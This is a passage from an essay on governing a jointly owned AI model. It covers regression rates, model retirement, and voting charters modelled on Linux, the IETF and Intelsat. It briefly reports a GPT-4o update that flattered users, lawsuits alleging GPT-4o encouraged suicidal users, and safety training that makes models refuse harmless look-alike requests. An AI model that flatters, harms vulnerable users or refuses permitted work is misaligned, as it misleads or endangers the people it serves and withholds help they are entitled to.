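Everything else the model does is undocumented behaviour. Suppose a clinic's software sends a patient to a nurse whenever the model's answer contains the words "I can't help". If the next version says "I'm not able to help", the patient gets no nurse. Nobody promised the exact wording, but under Torvalds's rule this would be a regression. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours. The kernel's developers can put up with that because they can undo a single change. A model's owners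 would have to undo the whole training run, or train again and hope the repair doesn't break something else, as with the laptops.

### Counting the answers that get worse

Suppose the owners test an old and a new version of the model on the same 10,000 queries. The old one answers 8,000 correctly and the new one 8,500.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
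| Old version wrong | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

The new version gained 900 correct answers and lost 400. The regression rate is the share of all queries that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong:

regression rate = 400 / 10,000 = 4%

Yan and colleagues called this the negative flip rate in a 2021 study of image classifiers. A company whose product already worked may care more about the share of previously correct answers that were lost, which is 400 out of 8,000, or 5%. If its product needs 20 correct answers in a row, and each has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, a task that used to work will still work only about 36% of the time.

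The two totals alone would not have shown any of this, because a rise from 8,000 to 8,500 can involve no lost answers or as many as 1,500. Owners who publish only an average score therefore leave out the number of lost answers, which is the figure existing users most need.

Some of the 400 may be due to chance, because a model's output is usually partly random. If the old version had an even chance of answering each of 1,000 queries correctly, running it twice on them would produce about 250 apparent regressions with no change to the model. The owners should therefore compare the old version with itself first, and count only the losses above the number found in that comparison.

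#### What studies have found

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The share of correct answers on whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The second drop happened mostly because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and most of the code ran once the researchers removed them. The marks were harmless or even helpful to a person reading the answer, but they would have broken a program that ran it automatically.

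In *MUSCLE*, a 2024 study from Apple, Echterhoff and colleagues trained adapters for the same tasks, in the same way, on older and newer base models. The derivative models built on newer bases were generally better, but they got some questions wrong that the older ones had answered correctly. The ten organisations would face this problem with every new base, even if none of them changed its own training.

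The researchers then trained another adapter, partly on the older model's answers. It reduced the number of lost answers by up to 40%, for example in the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. At best, this would cut the 400 lost answers in the example above to 240. Yan and colleagues had used a similar idea, training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on examples the old one got right. They could also reduce regressions by combining the outputs of several models, but then users have to run all of them.

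A new model that imitates the old one closely may gain less. If the owners reduced the losses from 400 to 240 but the gains also fell from 900 to 700, the new version would answer 8,460 queries correctly instead of 8,500. A low regression rate therefore favours the people whom the model already serves well. The trade would be good for a hospital with a tested product, but poor for a language community whose queries were mostly among the 2,000 that the old version got wrong.

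A trial release would help find regressions that the common tests miss. Linux kernel developers ask people to try early versions for this reason. A faulty change is easy to remove before a release, but weeks afterward, other software may depend on something that came with it. A company could run its confidential queries on the trial version and report only the failure rate, without showing the queries to its rivals.

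### Pinned weights and withdrawn models

A company that has downloaded open weights can pin its version, which means using the same file until it chooses to switch. Updates to the shared model then can't break its product. Even if a new version has a regression rate of 4%, it won't harm companies that haven't tested it and are still using the old one. Pinning resembles Unicode's practice of never altering a published version. However, a company that pins goes without later improvements and must keep the software that runs the model secure.

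With a hosted model, the developer decides how long the old version stays available. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT's menu without warning when GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users protested that they had lost a warmer personality they were attached to. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

On its second attempt, OpenAI gave users only 15 days' notice. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Developers could keep using it through OpenAI's API for the time being. Chrome's developers also measure use before removing a web feature, but for them 0.1% of page visits would be a strong argument against removal. The two figures measure different things, but 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was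 still hundreds of thousands of people.

Business customers get clearer terms. As of early 2026, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In 2025, Microsoft promised to keep each OpenAI model on its cloud service available for at least a year after the model's full launch. A small company can probably test a replacement in 60 days, but a hospital that needs a regulator's approval may need longer.

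In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could still bring a model back, but that doesn't help a customer whose product stops working in the meantime.

Keeping an old version available need not cost much if few people use it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and just fits on two processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 an hour per processor, one copy would cost about $35,000 a year to run, or $3,500 for each of the ten organisations. Heavy use would cost far more, and staff would have to keep testing the old version for safety. But a group that has spent $100 million on training can afford to run both versions for a year.

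One clear advantage of hosting is that the developer can undo a bad update for everyone. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Standard tests and a trial with some users had gone well, although a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. This was close to the kernel's practice of removing a faulty change first, and it worked because OpenAI still had the earlier version and controlled the servers. The owners of a downloadable model can only publish a correction and ask people to install it.

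### When the old version should not survive

Unicode can promise never to change a character's name because a misspelt name is harmless, but a model's faults can injure people. By the end of 2025, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives who were suicidal. The warm, agreeable manner some users wanted back was close to the trait the families blamed. A promise to keep GPT-4o available and unchanged forever would have preserved both the manner and the trait.

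Even a well-designed safety fix will show up as a regression. Suppose 150 of the 400 lost answers were to questions about medicine doses that the new version refuses on purpose. The owners should count these separately, since they are the aim of the change. They should also name the kinds of question they intend to affect before they run the test. Otherwise they could afterwards call any unintended loss a safety measure.

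Kernel developers can usually close a security hole by rewriting a few lines, without breaking the program that relied on it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it refuse harmless ones that look similar. The owners could instead keep the old weights and add a filter that checks requests and answers. That would work on their own servers, but anyone running a downloaded copy could leave the filter out.

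Unlawful data creates a sharper conflict, because the old version's existence may itself be the problem. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images, included links to images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used LAION's lists to train image models such as Stable Diffusion. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in August 2024. That same month, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had released, from Hugging Face without a public explanation. The removal broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's page, but anyone with a saved copy could keep using it, and other people soon offered copies of their own.

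A court could order a shared model's owners to stop distributing a version, or a patient whose records the version can reproduce could validly demand their removal. Retraining is the only exact way to remove a member's data, but it produces a new version and leaves the old one unchanged. If the owners had promised never to withdraw a version, they would have to break either the promise or the law.

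Any promise to keep old versions available therefore needs exceptions for serious danger and legal orders. But owners could also use these exceptions to save money or push users towards a new product. One reason to keep them narrow is that, according to the Linux kernel documentation, developers who thought their case deserved an exception have almost always been wrong.

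## Which of these rules would work for a jointly owned model?

If the owners of a model promise to keep old versions available except in cases of serious danger, someone has to decide what counts as serious. The older bodies have procedures for choosing who decides and for challenging the decision. People who have compared AI with the internet disagree about how well those procedures would suit AI.

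### Four views of the comparison

Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf of Google want an "IETF for AI". Cerf helped design TCP/IP, the protocols that carry data across the internet. In CACM's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, they argue that people trusted TCP/IP because no company or government controlled it. The body they propose would write standards for how AI systems communicate, and neutral registries would manage identifiers for models and agents. They aren't proposing a shared model, and they warn against centralising everything in "one foundational model".

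*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) praises how the IETF holds its leaders to account, though it doesn't recommend copying the IETF exactly. Twenty eligible participants can petition for a randomly chosen committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote. By contrast, the two lead maintainers of MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, hold their posts for life. For its first three years, the Agentic AI Foundation lets Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each veto changes to its charter, because they donated its first projects.

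Others favour private standards that companies adopt voluntarily. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, call this a "second-best" approach and compare it mainly with government regulation, which they consider slower and less expert. Their standards would include rules for testing models, disclosing their limits and reporting faults. They accept that large companies can dominate the process, and suggest requiring agreement within each group of participants. Suppose civil society groups make up 15% of a standards body and most of them object to a proposal. Without this requirement, the body can still declare consensus if the other 85% agree and have genuinely tried to answer the objections.

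A third camp wants collective control of data and computing power as well as weights. In *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, calls open weights "a revocable gift" because the company that publishes them can keep the data and training code and stop publishing new versions. Stasenko proposes a cooperative that would use the income from running a model to train the next one. Its licence would require derivative models to stay open and commercial users to pay a share of their income. In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth had earlier suggested shared ownership for people who supply data for later training. Stasenko is right that people can lose access to the next version, but nobody can take back the copies they already have. The proposed licence may also be hard to enforce if copyright doesn't cover weights.

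Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher with long experience of internet governance, doubts that the comparison helps much. He argues in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that the internet's rules suited resources that had to be unique, such as domain names. He adds that hardly anyone wants "one world, one AI" the way people wanted "one world, one Internet". Mark Datysgeld similarly argues, in a comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, that everyone needs the same root for domain names, but people who dislike a model's rules can copy the weights and retrain them.

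The internet's rules are more useful to the joint owners of a model than to the AI industry in general, where the doubters have a good case. Owners who pay for one model together share a single resource and have to agree on its next version. Datysgeld's way out also works much better for the current weights than for the next large training run, which a dissatisfied owner may be unable to afford. Mok, too, thinks AI could learn from the internet's bottom-up decisions and sharing of power.

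### Five differences that matter

Torvalds can drop one change from a kernel release and keep the rest, but a model's owners have to settle its size, tokenizer and main data before a training run, and then pay for the whole run. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading run would cost $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028. It proposes that middle-sized countries share this cost, since training costs the same however many people later use the model. The IETF's rule that discussion continues until the group has answered every objection works less well for such a large, indivisible decision. If the owners had already reserved 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each, a two-week last call would cost them $6.7 million, so they need to settle objections before they reserve the processors.

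A standards body can settle a dispute by visibly changing a sentence. Owners might agree that their model should be "careful" with medical questions, but training turns that word into thousands of responses that nobody wrote down. This weakens W3C's formal objection, which works best when the objector can propose a different text. Tests can partly replace the text, but Mueller and Yoo warn that AI risks "often resist simple performance metrics". They use this against regulators' targets, but it applies equally to targets set by owners. Owners can't avoid the problem by promising neutrality either, because a model has to choose what to answer, while a network can treat all messages alike. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* reports Renata Mielli's view that net neutrality may not carry over to AI, because AI systems aren't neutral.

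Released weights can't be recalled, so the Linux kernel's practice of removing a bad change first and discussing it later would work less well for a model. A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers one way to avoid this problem. A group of countries would build AI able to do nearly all economically useful work, encrypt its weights and divide them among the founders. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Owners who want an open release can't keep the weights encrypted, so they have to hear appeals before releasing them.

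Models can also help people do harm, a problem the internet has had too. In November 1988, a self-copying program by the student Robert Morris disabled more than 6,000 computers. Bucknall and colleagues describe the decades of work it has taken to add security to protocols designed for a small group of trusted users. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals. The risk of misuse therefore weakens the case for working entirely in public and correcting faults after release. A public list of the dangerous requests a model fails to refuse would help attackers. A few outside testers could see the details while everyone else saw only the pass rates, but the owners would then have to trust the testers.

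Finally, models change in months, while standards often take years to develop. About 15 months after its launch, MCP had roughly 70,000 servers (programs that offer tools to models). The internet took about two decades to connect a similar number of computers. This pace weakens the case for promises meant to last forever and for approval procedures that can drag on like the 18-month TLS dispute. But Mueller and Yoo point out that majority votes and short comment periods can shut out people with fewer resources.

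Trying to settle everything in advance doesn't work well either. In the 1980s, ISO's committees designed a complete rival to TCP/IP before anyone had built a working version of their design. Governments backed it, but it was so complicated that companies struggled to make compatible products. By the early 1990s, many of those committees were using email over TCP/IP to coordinate their own work.

### Which mechanisms carry over?

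Rules about who decides generally transfer better to a jointly owned model than rules about changing the product, because many rules about changes assume that people can change one part without affecting the rest.

| Mechanism | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral body that holds the rights and the name (IETF) | As it is | Node.js and its fork could reunite under the old name once a foundation looked after it |
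| Published reasons for rulings (W3C) | As it is | The TLS chairs' unexplained "7/10" prolonged the argument |
| One vote for related companies (W3C) | As it is | It stops a company from gaining votes through subsidiaries, whatever the product |
| Early review for every language (W3C) | As it is | Cambodia objected after companies had started building Khmer software |
| Rough consensus (IETF) | With a deadline and a default | People could use standalone ML-KEM during the TLS dispute, but a new model has no earlier version |
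| Formal objection (W3C) | With a ruling before release | One Council took eight months, and weights can't be recalled |
| Randomly chosen selectors and recall (IETF) | With a pool from outside the owners | The IETF has thousands of participants, while a model may have five owners |
| Separate control of money and technical work (Linux Foundation) | With a computing budget fixed in advance | Maintainers can accept a patch for free, but extra training text costs money |
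| Stability policy (Unicode) | For the tokenizer and input format only | A misspelt character name is harmless, but a model's faults can injure people |
| No regressions (Linux) | With a limit on the rate | Newer base models lose some answers that older ones got right |
| Right to fork (Linux, Node.js) | With access to saved versions and the training recipe | The io.js developers needed only the code and their own time |
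| Settling disputes by adding characters (Unicode) | No | A new character leaves old text alone, but a new token can change how a model reads it |
| Removing one bad change (Linux) | No | Torvalds could remove the disk change alone, but later training builds on earlier training |
| Share-alike licence (Linux) | No | The kernel's licence relies on copyright, which may not cover weights |

### A charter for five unequal members

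Suppose five members raise $100 million for a model. A cloud company supplies $60 million of it in computing time. A software company pays $16 million, a ministry $12 million, a university $8 million and a language institute $4 million.

Intelsat, which several governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite system, also had one dominant member. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these decisions, that requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them forever. The founders accepted these terms quickly because they had agreed to renegotiate them later, and the new agreement of 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

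The charter below uses the same cap. The cloud company gets 40 votes out of 100, and the others divide the remaining 60 in proportion to what they pay, which gives the software company 24 votes, the ministry 18, the university 12 and the language institute 6.

| Decision | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Data and tokenizer | Each member chooses what to offer, and all five choose the mixture | Two thirds of the votes and three members |
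| Training | The members set a budget and a written mandate, and a technical team does the rest | More than half the votes and three members |
| Behaviour | The members set limits and tests before the run | More than half the votes to add a safety limit; two thirds and three members to remove one |
| Release of the weights | The members, after seeing the test results | Two thirds of the votes and four members |
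| Appeal | Three outside judges, who publish their reasons | Two judges, within 21 days and before release |
| Exit | Each member for itself | Notice before the members set the next budget |

If the members can't agree on the data within 30 days, 60 votes are enough to decide. Either the four smaller members together or the cloud company with two or more allies could then end most deadlocks. The members also renegotiate all the votes after the second model, so that early advantages don't become permanent. Mueller and Yoo's rule about separate groups would give a group of one a veto, so the charter applies it only to the text reserved for the institute's language, which nobody can cut without the institute's consent.

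The rules deliberately make it easier to add a safety limit than to remove one. But the ministry, the software company and the university together have 54 votes and could call a ban on political criticism a safety limit. Each proposal to add a limit must therefore name the harm the limit would prevent and a test for that harm, and anyone can ask the judges to check that it does.

#### A new tokenizer after release

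Suppose the released model needs eight times as many tokens for text in a language that no member represents as for English, and speakers of that language ask for a new tokenizer. The charter lets outsiders appeal only before release, and the tokenizer of a released version is frozen because other people's derivative models rely on it. The members could instead publish a second version with, say, 10,000 tokens added to the vocabulary.

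The extra vocabulary tokens would add about 82 million weights to a model the size of the smaller Apertus, or 1% of the total. By the rule of thumb and prices used earlier, training the model on another 50 billion tokens of text would cost about $3,300 in computing time. Finding good text and testing a second version would cost far more.

The charter fails here because it doesn't require anyone to do any of this. The speakers have no votes, and the institute, which could take up their case, has only six. A small fund that the institute could spend without a vote would solve more of the problem than a right of appeal. If the owners build on somebody else's model, even an early review would come too late, because they would inherit that model's tokenizer. This would happen in Project Tapestry, where the base-training group's tasks include choosing an existing open-weights model to start from,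 according to the AI Alliance.

#### The main supplier of computing power opposes a safety limit

Before release, tests show that the model can find and exploit security flaws in hospital software. The university proposes that the model refuse requests to do this. The cloud company objects because its customers pay for security testing, but it loses the vote 60 to 40. The company appeals, and the judges uphold the limit.

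The company can still block the release, because a release needs two thirds of the votes and the other four members have only 60. It can refuse to support the release unless the others drop the limit. Lowering the release threshold would remove this threat, but it would also make it easier to release a dangerous model that nobody can recall. The charter could forbid members from blocking a release over an objection they have already lost, but the company would probably find another reason to block it. Forethought's draft treaty has the same weakness, because it would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs two thirds.

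Even if the company allows the release, it can retrain its own copy without the limit, and the charter can only stop it from using the official name. It can also refuse to supply processors for the next model, which would cost each of the other four two and a half times as much. Forethought suggests giving every founding country a switch that can shut down the data centres. Members could use it to stop a training run they oppose, but not to make a company start one.

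Intelsat's early history is more encouraging, because its members made most decisions unanimously even though the United States could have outvoted everyone else on routine matters. The United States needed partners because it wanted a system that looked international. A cloud company might accept a limit on its power for a similar reason, if hospitals and governments trusted a jointly owned model more than the company's own.

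#### A member withdraws its data between versions

After the first model comes out, the ministry withdraws its newspaper archive. It gives notice in time, so the members leave the archive out of the new data. But they plan to build the second version by training the first one further, which costs $10 million instead of $100 million. The second version will therefore start with what the first learned from the archive.

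*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) separates consent to training from control over who may change, use, redistribute or withdraw the finished model. This distinction helps explain why the ministry may feel cheated. It consented to training, but its 18 votes don't give it control of the model. If the ministry simply changed its mind, its lack of control seems fair, because the others paid for training on the understanding that the archive was available.

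Suppose instead that a court finds that the ministry never had the right to share the archive, and orders the members to remove the archive's influence from the model. Retraining from scratch would cost them an extra $90 million, and the charter has no rule on who pays. Making the ministry pay is fair in principle, but it would owe seven and a half times its contribution, and the university or the institute could never pay a bill that size. Fear of such a bill might stop small members from offering any data.

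Keeping risky data in a removable module, as FlexOlmo does, would make this dispute much easier to resolve. In the modular systems that *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes, a contributor could also limit its part to certain uses instead of withdrawing it.

### Can a committee train a good model?

A consortium whose charter handles all three disputes fairly could still produce a bad model. Lambert doubts that a consortium could stay focused enough to train a good one, and ISO's rival to TCP/IP shows why. It became complex because its designers had to reconcile many competing interests, and each compromise made it harder to build.

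The owners of a jointly owned model don't have to train it themselves. Intelsat's members left the management to an American company, COMSAT, which hired other companies through competition to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, a year after its founding, and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. Forethought's draft likewise proposes paying one or more AI companies to do the development. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes that two independent expert boards guide the work while the member countries keep ultimate control.

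The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that choices about training data, tests, safety checks and release thresholds involve values and could benefit from many people's views. It treats the number of layers in a model as a technical matter that doesn't suit a community vote.

The five members' mandate might set a $100 million budget, a nine-month deadline, a minimum amount of text in each member's language and a maximum rate of dangerous medical answers. The team would need a vote to move more than 5% of the training text from one subject to another. The members could replace the team's head between runs, but during a run they could do so only if the team broke the mandate, since a new head might want to start the run again.

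COMSAT is imperfect evidence for this arrangement. It had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed, so Intelsat's speed came largely from one member's head start. A mandate for a satellite is also much easier to write, because engineers can check whether the satellite carries the promised number of calls. A model's developers will face choices that no mandate foresaw, such as whether to accept slightly worse Tamil in return for much better programming. If they have to ask the committee every time, the committee is making the decisions again. Otherwise, the developers are making some of the owners' value judgements for them.

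The owners can limit this by having the team report results for each language and subject during the run, and by changing the next mandate if they dislike the team's choices. This arrangement requires a single team, which a company or a national laboratory could provide fairly easily. Project Tapestry is attempting the harder task of training with "no single authority over the run", in the words of AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI*. The project's partners could still have one small team design the training rounds and merge the results.

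The team would also have to be very good. Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about recruiting, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But these researchers might not leave well-paid jobs to work under a mandate from five owners. The owners would have to offer enough money and computing power, and then leave the researchers alone for most of the run. The owners would still need the power to replace the team. Intelsat's members used such a power in the 1970s, when they took the management away from COMSAT.
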